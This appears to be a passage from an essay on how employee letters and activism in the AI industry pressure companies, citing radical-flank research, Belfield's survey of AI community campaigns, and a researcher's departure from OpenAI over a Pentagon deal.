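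More extreme groups might make a limited letter look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested a similar idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In their experiments, people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as damaging property. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. Organisations that campaign peacefully for a complete halt to AI development may therefore help the moderate letters less than expected, although the experiments studied members of the public, and executives deciding whether to launch a product may respond differently.

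There is less research on technology workers. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) surveyed six years of campaigns, including the one against Project Maven. He attributed their successes to AI researchers' shared culture and bargaining power, since many companies were competing for few people. He did not test whether precise demands worked better than vague ones. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, similarly argued in autumn 2026 that companies respond partly because they fear losing the staff they need.

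If Belfield and Wiblin are right, who signs a letter matters more to a company than what the letter demands. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the Pentagon deal, and hers was the only departure Fortune could confirm. If 30 senior researchers had said in advance that they would follow her, OpenAI might have taken even a vague letter very seriously.
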